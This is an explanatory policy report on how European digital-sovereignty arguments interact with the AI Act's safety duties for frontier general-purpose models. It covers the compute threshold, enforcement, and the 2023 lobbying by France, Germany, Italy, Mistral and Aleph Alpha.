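# Digital sovereignty and European support for frontier AI safety regulation

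## What do digital sovereignty and frontier safety regulation mean in Europe?

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the European Union (EU), to make and carry out its own choices about digital technology. European officials often call it technological sovereignty. Frontier safety regulation legally requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) to assess and reduce the risk of severe, large-scale harm, such as harm from weapons, cyberattacks, or people losing control of an AI system. The EU wants to depend less on foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services and AI models. It also has the AI Act, a 2024 law that puts safety duties on the makers of the largest models, most of them American companies.

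### Competing definitions of digital sovereignty

The EU's institutions and member states have defined digital sovereignty several times, and the definitions do not match. In June 2025, the *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025) by the European Parliament's industry committee defined "European sovereignty" as the ability to build "capacity, resilience and security by reducing strategic dependencies". It described technological sovereignty as the capacity to design, develop and scale up the digital technologies that Europe needs. The full Parliament adopted the report's resolution in January 2026 by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions. Five days after the committee's report, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published *State of the Digital Decade 2025* (2025), which uses the word "sovereignty" in its full title but does not define it in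 the main text.

The member states focused on choice and regulation, whereas the parliamentary committee wrote mainly about dependencies and production. In the Berlin Declaration of November 2025, formally the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they defined digital sovereignty as the ability to "act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", and later added the ability to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies. Austria initiated the text and all the member states adopted it (Council of the European Union, 2025). The declaration is not binding, and its signatories reject self-sufficiency as "neither realistic nor desirable".

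Two newer definitions appeared in June 2026. The Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) leaned towards production, defining sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies and to resist foreign interference. Two weeks later, the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) added that a state, an administration or a private organisation should have "final decision-making authority" over its own processes. The term still seems to lack a clear, shared definition, as the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, concluded in *Open but Not Powerless* (2025).

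Most of the disagreement goes away once three meanings are kept apart.

*Legal authority over foreign firms* is the power to write rules and make companies based elsewhere obey them. Meyers (2025), in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?*, uses "sovereignty" in this sense, as did Parliament when it insisted that the EU must remain sovereign in enforcing its laws. The Berlin Declaration mentions enforcement, but *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls for a stronger commitment to applying EU law against powerful non-EU companies.

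*Industrial capacity* means having European chips, data centres, models and firms. The Commission's 2026 definition is mostly about this. France and Germany propose measuring it by criteria such as where a supplier does its research and where its skilled staff work.

*Freedom from a supplier's decisions* means that no outside company or government can cut off a service that Europe needs and leave it without a workable alternative. The standard example is a "kill switch", a US order to suspend the cloud services that many European firms run on. Meyers considers such an order very unlikely, but very costly if it happened. (His think tank, CERRE, lists Apple, Amazon and Microsoft among the members that supported the paper; they bear no responsibility for its contents.) France and Germany ask for systems that let a customer change provider "within reasonable time and financial expenditure". For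 an essential public service, changing provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring systems, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff (Tran, *Who Can Change Course?*, 2026).

Europe can have one of these without the others. Tran points out that a state can keep full legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to leave the company that runs it. A model hosted at home may depend on foreign chips and software updates. Meyers doubts that having European products on the market would help much if customers had to drop a foreign supplier at short notice. Industrial capacity also affects legal authority. The Joint Research Centre warns of a "credibility gap" if the EU prescribes more than it can realistically enforce. Imposing a safety duty on a Californian AI company is an exercise of legal authority that doesn't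 require a European competitor, though enforcing the duty might.

### How dependent is Europe?

EU institutions often repeat that Europe relies on non-EU suppliers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, but the figure is less well supported than its wide use suggests. Parliament's committee gave it without explaining how it was calculated. The Commission credits it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and to its own *State of the Digital Decade 2025*, but the only 80% figure on foreign dependence in the latter's main text is the share of EU companies' semiconductor suppliers with headquarters outside the EU. The figure is not a measured share of spending, and it is unclear what else a single percentage covering products, infrastructure and intellectual property would be a share of.

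Any such count depends on how "foreign" is defined. The *DDI Methodology*, from CASSIS at the University of Bonn, classifies a technology as foreign-controlled if a foreign company owns it or if it is produced or operated abroad. An American-owned data centre in Frankfurt is foreign under this definition, but would be European if only location counted.

Figures for single markets are more reliable. According to the Commission, which draws on the market research firm Synergy Research Group, EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three US companies hold over 70%. The largest EU operator has about 2%. The Joint Research Centre, citing a 2023 Commission document, gives US firms over 90%, which cannot be true of the same market if EU firms have 15% of it. A European Parliament briefing (2025) puts payments to foreign cloud and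 software vendors at roughly €264 billion a year, around 1.5% of EU GDP. The *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty*, by the associations Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and Voice, attributes the same sum to an April 2025 study by the consultancy Asteres. The figure covers software and cloud services sold to businesses, not consumer spending or hardware.

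AI computing capacity matters most for frontier AI, but nobody has a full register of the world's AI chips. The usual estimate is that Europe has about 5% of the global total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario, assumes this figure, revising down the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. The 6–7% figure is based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025.

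The 5% figure looks about right or a little low in a rough check against other counts. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts European capacity in operation at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, about an eleventh of the roughly 1.4 million in the United States. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The research group Epoch AI, using customs records for its *Geopolitics of AI* pages, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An eleventh of the US share would give Europe between 6% and 7%.

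The ratio is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times what RAND finds in Europe and the United States together, so the two must be counting different things. Dividing RAND's European figure by Stanford's total would give Europe under 1%, which is almost certainly wrong. Customs records also show where chips end up but not who owns them, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, wherever it is located.

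The European Commission is aiming for 15% of global computing capacity by 2030, according to *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026). That would be about three times Europe's present share, and of a much larger total. RAND's projection, which includes confirmed and likely projects, puts Europe at around 3.2 million H100-equivalents by then and the United States at 19.4 million or more. On that projection, Europe would move from about an eleventh of American capacity to about a sixth.

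### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act regulates how people use AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, ranging from banned uses, such as social scoring, through high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to uses with little or no risk. A model that can write a poem, debug a program and rank job applicants does not fit this scheme, because its maker cannot know what customers will do with it. Articles 51 to 56 therefore put duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

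Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and to give that documentation to the authorities on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limits for those companies to meet their own obligations. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the documentation duties to authorities and to companies building on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

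None of this is yet frontier safety regulation. That begins with Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk: large-scale risk, arising from the most capable models, to things like public health, public security or society as a whole. Their providers must do four further things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
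- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act does not require providers to obtain a licence before release. It also does not specify how much risk is too much or how companies should assess it, so "assess and mitigate" could mean a two-page memo or a year of experiments.

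The code of practice of July 2025 fills in that detail, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that refuses must still meet all the duties in Articles 53 to 55 and persuade the regulator that its own methods are adequate. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it complies, at least until Europe's standards bodies produce formal technical standards. Those standards would go further by giving companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

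### The 10^25 threshold

Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications. For most language models a simple approximation gives the number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

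Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model exceeds the threshold, but with 16 trillion training tokens it would come to 9.6 × 10^24, just under it. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. The legal count is cumulative and covers more than one training run. The Act's recitals include later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

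A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. These exceptions matter because computing power is only a proxy for capability. As developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and still cover older ones that are far behind the frontier. The category "model with systemic risk" therefore overlaps heavily with "frontier AI" but is not identical to it.

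### Who decides what

The Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can amend them, and both must agree before a law passes. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can block this.

The Commission is also the only enforcer of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It works through its AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own evaluations. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, including the rules on high-risk uses. The member states also advise the Commission through the AI Board, and they keep sole responsibility for national security.

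## How could sovereignty arguments help or hurt safety rules?

Sovereignty arguments can affect the duties on frontier models when legislators write them, when governments set budgets, and when the Commission decides how firmly to enforce them. At least eight mechanisms are plausible, four that would hurt safety rules and four that would help, and several could operate at once.

### Four ways to weaken safety rules

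*Sparing a European champion.* If a government decides that Europe needs its own frontier developer, the developer may tell ministers that safety duties take up staff and time that its richer American rivals can easily spare. The government may then argue for lighter duties in the Council, and if it finds enough allies, the law becomes weaker for every provider. This happens only if the duties are a heavy burden for a developer of that size and ministers treat its interest as the national interest. They may not, because protecting the champion means taking sides between European firms. Most European AI companies build products on other companies' models, and Farrell (2025), in *Can the EU’s Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership?*, argues that these companies gain from strict duties on model makers, because otherwise they carry the risk of a faulty model themselves.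 The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small European technology companies, supported the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Sovereignty arguments can hurt safety rules by using up attention and money. If sovereignty means chips, data centres and European models, the gap with the United States looks like an emergency, and officials' time and public money go into closing it. *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 initiatives in just four Commission communications. Worry about the gap can also become an argument against the rules themselves. Draghi, who wrote the 2024 competitiveness report, later demanded a pause in applying the AI Act "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to Verfassungsblog (2026). *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) names fear of missing out as one of the main reasons for the Commission's turn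 away from regulation.

The mechanism assumes that attention and money are in fixed supply, which is only partly true. Money for a data centre does not normally come out of the AI Office's salary budget, and a Commission that spends more on AI might also hire more people who understand it. It is also unclear how much of this is about sovereignty, since someone who cares only about growth could want the same pause even if all of Europe's suppliers were European.

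European companies and governments rely on American models and cloud services, which can make regulators afraid to enforce safety rules. Officials expect that a large fine, or an order to withdraw a model, would bring tariffs or a loss of service, so they delay. *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, recounts one such threat. In November 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker EU laws on digital markets and online content, though he did not name the AI Act. Perugini's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that Europe loses regulatory sovereignty whether it enforces its rules or retreats from them.

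The evidence on how much fear affects enforcement is mixed. *Europe's Digital Sovereignty is a Democratic Imperative* (Schwope, 2025) describes the Commission as cautious for geopolitical reasons, but also reports fines of €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Any harm to enforcement from this fear is also hard to count against sovereignty arguments, because it comes from dependence, which supporters of sovereignty want to end. If they succeed, regulators will have less to fear, though probably not for many years.

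Sovereignty arguments can hurt safety rules when politicians describe AI as a race, because a rule that delays a developer by three months then seems to give an opponent that time. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows developers down substantially, and that being ahead adds more to national security than oversight does. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

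Abiri's evidence comes mainly from the United States and China, and the argument is weaker in Europe. A leading country may fear being overtaken, but the EU is already behind. Moës and colleagues put American AI supercomputing capacity at about sixteen times the EU's. If capabilities spread within months, a follower can acquire them without giving up its rules. It also has a selfish reason to want the leaders slowed down. Race language might still persuade ministers and voters who never examine the logic. The AI Now Institute says Europe's lag in AI has come to symbolize its general lack of competitiveness and sovereignty.

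### Four ways to strengthen them

Imposing a safety duty on an American developer shows that the EU has legal authority over foreign firms, so dropping the duty under American pressure is a visible defeat. This gives politicians who care little about AI risk a reason to defend the duty. Along these lines, ECFR argues that softening digital law invites further demands from Washington, and Farrell argues that a strong code of practice would return agency to the EU.

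A government can demonstrate its authority with almost any digital rule, so sovereignty arguments need not lead to safety rules. It can bring a copyright claim or fine an app store without ever asking whether a model helps people make biological weapons. *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the AI Act's aims depend on infrastructure and skills that the law itself cannot create. Huq (2025), a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that Europe has much authority beyond its borders. Other countries that pass similar digital laws may, in Huq's view, simply be adopting common solutions.

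*Shifting costs to foreign companies.* Legislators find it easy to vote for a rule that protects their voters at the expense of companies in another country. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) summarises a related pattern that the researchers Farrand and Carrapico call "regulatory mercantilism", in which EU policies favour domestic actors and present foreign companies as threats. This works only if foreign developers absorb the cost. They could instead charge European customers more or release models later in Europe, and their government could retaliate. The rule also becomes harder to support politically as soon as a European company has to comply.

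Public investment can give the AI Office some of the computing power and engineers it needs to test models and check developers' safety claims itself. The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank CFG argues that none of its proposals for preparing Europe for advanced AI will work well without in-house technical expertise, and wants governments to pay AI specialists nearly what industry pays.

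Skilled engineers are probably scarcer than computing power for a regulator, since testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it. The regulator is not guaranteed either, because governments build the new computing centres mainly for companies and researchers, and engineers trained with public money can leave to work for AI developers.

Sovereignty arguments could help safety advocates build a larger coalition for public control over AI, especially after the US suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe far-fetched may still object to a foreign government being able to switch off a service that a hospital relies on.

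But people who want control over the supply of AI may have no interest in making it safer, and building European models would satisfy them just as well. The EU's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, concludes that Europe must develop its own "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" to avoid new dependencies. Fear of losing access to a model can even conflict with concern about its dangers. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes how the American order shut down Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack and defence skills, and disrupted the work of people using it to secure vulnerable systems. Those people wanted more access to a dangerous model, so a European safety rule that delayed its release would have annoyed them too.

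### Why one European firm makes a difference

Suppose that ten companies have models above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, and that meeting the safety duties costs each of them €20 million a year. (Both numbers are invented for the example.)

| | No European firm above the threshold | One European firm above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms above the threshold | 10 | 9 |
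| Cost to foreign firms | €200 million | €180 million |
| Cost to European firms | €0 | €20 million |
| Developers lobbying their own EU government | None | One |

Although only a tenth of the cost has moved to Europe, the duties now face opposition from a company that employs European voters and can call a European minister. That company also has more at stake. A cost of €20 million is 4% of annual revenue for a European company with revenue of €500 million, compared with 0.04% for a foreign company with revenue of €50 billion.

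An exemption for European companies alone would be easy to challenge in a trade dispute, so a champion will more likely ask for lighter duties for everyone, or for a criterion that suits it, such as a higher threshold or an exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In this example, abolishing the duties for everyone would save the champion €20 million and its foreign competitors €180 million. The same reasoning underlies Farrell's claim that a weaker code of practice would almost exclusively benefit large American companies.

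Europe is close to the second case. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be above the threshold. The French company Mistral made two of them and was the only EU developer on the list. Epoch AI puts the two models at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations but marks both estimates as imprecise, so the smaller model could well be below the threshold. But a firm that expects to cross the threshold already has a reason to object, as Mistral did while the AI Act was under negotiation.

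Mistral AI also sells sovereignty as a product. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes an offer to give companies and countries control over their models and computing, and a plan for up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030. The more governments rely on that offer, the more carefully they will listen when the company complains about a rule. However, Farrell lists Mistral among the companies that have played down regulation as the cause of Europe's weakness in AI.

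*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If the Commission leaves the threshold where it is, more European developers will probably cross it, and several will oppose a rule that once applied almost entirely to large foreign companies. If the Commission raises it, the safety duties will no longer apply to some of the models they now cover.

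### Do safety rules cost Europe its technology industry?

The champion, competitiveness and race mechanisms all draw strength from the belief that regulation is why Europe lags behind. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes this. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73%. But she traces it mainly to four other causes:

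- a fragmented single market, which makes it hard to grow across borders;
- underdeveloped capital markets;
- harsh bankruptcy laws, which discourage founders from taking risks;
- immigration policies that do little to attract foreign talent.

Farrell adds that the American tech giants were founded before the EU had much digital regulation, and that Europe produced no equivalents in those years either.

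This is good evidence that regulation doesn't explain the whole gap, but weaker evidence that new rules are harmless. The gap opened decades ago, and its main causes may not be what holds back a company founded in 2023, which competes under today's laws. Bradford also writes about privacy, antitrust and content rules across the digital economy, while the duties on frontier models came later and cover only a few firms.

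Advocates of deregulation have a better argument than the one about Europe's lack of tech giants. Bradford herself cites work by the economists Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen showing that companies hesitate to invest when hiring more employees would bring more regulatory oversight. A threshold in training compute could similarly lead a European developer just below it to train a smaller model than it otherwise would. No such case is known, and the effect would depend on whether the duties are expensive compared with the training run. They might not be for a company that has already spent tens of millions of euros on computing.

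Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, goes further than Bradford and argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) that deregulation itself erodes sovereignty. In Csernatoni's view, looser rules reduce oversight of foreign-owned AI infrastructure and shift influence over international standards from the EU to private companies and rival governments. They also do not remove the real obstacles, which are too little investment, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure, so Europe could give up its rules and still lack an AI industry. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States.

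The part about oversight is persuasive, since a government that repeals a duty on a foreign company has less control over that company. The part about influence is harder to show, particularly if Huq is right that the EU's influence was already modest. Csernatoni also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off entrepreneurs and investors. If so, removing rules might do some good even where the rules did little harm. Her main example of deregulation is the Commission's withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability, which concerned compensation for people harmed by AI systems. The directive would have complemented the AI Act's duties on frontier models, but it was separate from them.

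### Whose sovereignty?

Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thinks "AI sovereignty" is popular because it is vague. His article *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024) identifies three choices that the phrase hides. Sovereignty could set the EU against other AI powers, or citizens against large technology companies. It could mean competing in an AI race or staying out of one. It could serve Europeans alone or take account of people elsewhere.

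Mügge compared these options with Commission strategy documents since 2018 and with the negotiations on the AI Act, and found that the Commission chose the first option each time. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the Commission announced that "the race for global leadership" was under way, and its strategy documents contain little criticism of corporate motives. Parliament proposed amendments on issues such as environmental damage and help for people who lose out from digitalisation, but Mügge notes that little of this reached the final Act. Digital rights advocates can draw on this record for their strongest argument, that a European company can spy on people or discriminate against them as easily as an American one. Schwope gives the example of the German software company SAP, which abandoned diversity standards in response to politics in Washington.

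These findings fit the harmful mechanisms better than the helpful ones, but they concern AI policy in general, and the Commission that wrote of a race also proposed the AI Act. In a later lecture, which CEMES advertised as *EU AI-policy*, Mügge described a second difficulty, which is that the EU wants independence from American AI but its companies need American hardware and funding to keep progressing. A drive for sovereignty could increase dependence for some years, which would give regulators more to fear.

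Other researchers have studied sovereignty as a frame, a way of describing a problem that makes some solutions look natural. *Moving on to not fall behind?* (2024) examines how the EU, which used to respond to fears of decline by opening markets, began to steer investment towards particular technologies in the name of technological sovereignty, a shift the paper calls a "geo-dirigiste" turn. Lucenti, Bonnamy and colleagues (2026), in *‘Having Your (Digital) Cake and Eating It’*, read 64 speeches and policy texts, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and found that the EU came to reconcile its language of sovereignty with its older one of open connections to the world.

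Talk of sovereignty seems to go with real changes in policy. *Digital sovereignty* (Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues, 2024) introduces studies of nine areas of EU digital policy, which found moves towards more control of digital technology. But "more control" covers subsidies, procurement rules and safety duties alike. Because sovereignty can justify any of these, a speech about it is poor evidence of whether a government will support or oppose safety rules.

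### What one would expect to see

Better evidence would come from what governments do to the safety duties and who asks them to. If sovereignty draws attention, money or political support away from safety rules (crowding out), that evidence should differ from what we would see if the two supported each other or if sovereignty had no effect.

| Evidence | Crowding out | Mutual support | No effect |
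|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to safety duties | Duties weaken as sovereignty rises on the agenda | Duties survive or become stricter | Changes follow other events, such as accidents |
| Governments keenest on sovereignty | Ask for lighter duties | Defend the duties | Take the same positions as other governments |
| Budgets and staff | Capacity grows while safety work stagnates | Both grow, and regulators share the new capacity | The two move independently |
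| Reasons officials give | Sovereignty justifies cutting duties | Sovereignty justifies keeping them | Sovereignty rarely comes up |

American pressure and business lobbying could produce much of what the crowding-out column lists, even without sovereignty arguments. The timing is especially misleading because bad relations with Washington make Europeans talk more about sovereignty and also bring more American demands for weaker rules, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. Csernatoni describes large technology companies, other industries and member states pressing for a more flexible AI Act throughout its negotiation.

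The details of a change to the rules can help show whether it came from a European government protecting a national champion or from American pressure. The European government would probably want a threshold or exemption that fits its own company. Washington would probably want relief for the largest American developers, including from duties that no European company bears. A general weakening, as in the example of the ten companies, would satisfy both governments and so reveal little about which one was behind it.

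Comparing the AI Act with other laws is a more promising way to test whether sovereignty arguments are weakening its rules. According to ECFR, the Commission's simplification drive aims to cut administrative work by at least 25% for companies, and by 35% for smaller ones. If rules on subjects where nobody mentions digital sovereignty shrink as much as the AI rules do, sovereignty is probably not the main cause. Rules within the AI Act can also be compared. Many European companies make or use high-risk systems, but very few have models that fall under Article 55. If legislators mainly want to spare European firms, they should loosen the high-risk rules first. If American pressure is decisive, the duties on frontier models should be at least as likely to be loosened. If everyone is simply preoccupied with competitiveness, both sets of rules should be weakened.

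Sovereignty arguments are hard to separate from lobbying because lobbyists use them. A company that called a safety requirement too expensive in 2023 may call it a threat to European sovereignty in 2025, even though the company's interest has not changed. The new argument might persuade a minister whom the old one did not, in which case the appeal to sovereignty did matter, but showing this would require knowing what changed the minister's mind.

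Sovereignty arguments may also appear to have no effect because their effects cancel out. For example, fear of American suppliers might win a safety rule ten votes in Parliament while a champion's lobbying loses it ten others. Following each duty separately through drafting, budgeting and enforcement can help distinguish these effects, because they occur at different stages. A champion has most to gain from lobbying while legislators are still drafting, whereas fear of retaliation should matter most when the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

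## How did hopes for European champions change the AI Act's rules for large models?

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose models, which most people in Brussels then called foundation models (Euronews, 2024). The member states added some in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their rules covered general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its new Article 28b put legal duties on all providers of foundation models, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

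Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. On 17 October, Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, set out a plan for foundation models in *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023). All providers would have to document and evaluate their models. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, let outside testers vetted by a new AI Office attack the model before release, and submit to regular independent audits. The Office could suspend a model as a last resort.

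By the trilogue of 24 October, an agreement on these lines seemed likely, but within three weeks the governments of the EU's three most populous countries had turned against it. They did so even though the stricter duties would have applied mostly to non-European companies, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted.

### The joint paper

The change began at a meeting of the French, German and Italian economy ministers in Rome on 30 October. France persuaded the other two to support self-regulation, according to sources quoted in The Express Tribune's *Generative AI a stumbling block in EU legislation talks* (2023), a Reuters report. According to Tech Policy Press, the three countries opposed any rules for foundation models in a Council working group on 9 November, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of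 Parliament, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he left the room giving the Act at most a 10% chance.

Later that month, Italy, France and Germany explained their position in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card, a document giving such facts as the model's size, intended use, known limits and security test results. The paper took these examples from what the industry already published. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem, the EU could introduce penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment. The three governments also rejected two tiers of duties.

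Their main legal argument was that the Act regulates applications, and that the risks lie in applications "rather than in the technology itself". They also disliked "un-tested norms". Near the start, the paper makes the industrial argument, calling for rules that let "European players" emerge and carry Europe's values in the "global race of AI". The paper does not use the word "sovereignty", but ministers used it elsewhere. According to VentureBeat, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called AI sovereignty extremely important and added that the best regulation would achieve little without European companies.

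The three governments also had a commercial objection to tiers. Brussels Signal (2023) reports that they feared customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the big American ones had to follow a binding code, so an exemption meant to help the European companies would have hurt them.

The paper proposed relief from the rules for all developers, including OpenAI. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unusual for France and Germany to favour American technology firms, and attributed this to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer funded by SAP and Bosch.

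### How Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied

Most of what is known about the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence and draws here on work by French and German lobby watchdogs. Mistral, which had 22 employees, was founded in April 2023 and met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months. It also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a policy based on it the next. Polu did not name the policy in the quoted remark.

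Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder and adviser who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. He helped start an open letter in which 150 companies said the Act would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty". In October 2023 he said the law "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form. As a minister he had asked for more regulation, even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. PYMNTS reports that a French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the law.

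Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's summer retreat. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should cover applications but not models.

Aleph Alpha had publicly asked for something quite different, and much stricter than the joint paper, at least for closed models. On the day of the October trilogue, it joined two other companies in signing the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted tiers but rejected a computing threshold, because in their view training compute has no bearing on a model's risk. They wanted the tiers to depend on openness instead. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to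 responsible use would have few duties, while those that kept their model closed would need testing by vetted outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against regulating models themselves. In a post reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared a foundation model to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C, but not the language itself. He also said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) that safety was the job of those who build applications.

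The comparison with C is weaker than it sounds, because a capable model may give malware authors knowledge they lack, which C does not, and may do some of the work. Application developers also cannot easily remove a dangerous ability from someone else's model, or even find out that it is there. This difficulty was part of the reasoning behind the Spanish plan, which required model makers to give companies building on their models enough information to do so safely.

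### The case for binding rules

Members of Parliament, the internal market commissioner Thierry Breton and scores of AI researchers opposed self-regulation. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned in an open letter that self-regulation would probably "dramatically fall short of the standards required for foundation model safety". The Spanish presidency kept looking for a compromise.

Catastrophic risk was part of the case for binding rules but seldom the centre of it, and much of the coalition would have wanted such rules without any concern about an AI catastrophe. The October plan justified its upper tier by "risk to life or public health at large" and by mass disinformation, and it acknowledged that nobody fully understood the most capable models. Its closest reference to people losing control of a system was a mention of safeguards against "autonomous use" of AI to produce harmful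 output. Parliament had other priorities. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of its June position, the duties for systems like ChatGPT concern labelling AI-generated content, preventing illegal content and disclosing copyrighted training material.

### The December compromise

France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so with one more country they could have blocked the law in the Council. Negotiators were also short of time before the European elections of June 2024. The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November 2023, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2023). On 28 November the presidency sent governments a full draft, printed in a second note from the Council of the European Union. The presidency said the draft contained "only very limited obligations". Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December,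 after more than 36 hours of talks.

| | Spanish plan, 17 October | Joint paper, November | Presidency draft, 28 November | Deal, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on models | Two tiers | Model cards only | Two tiers | Two tiers |
| Training compute for the upper tier | Level of the best models expected in 2024–25 | No upper tier | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
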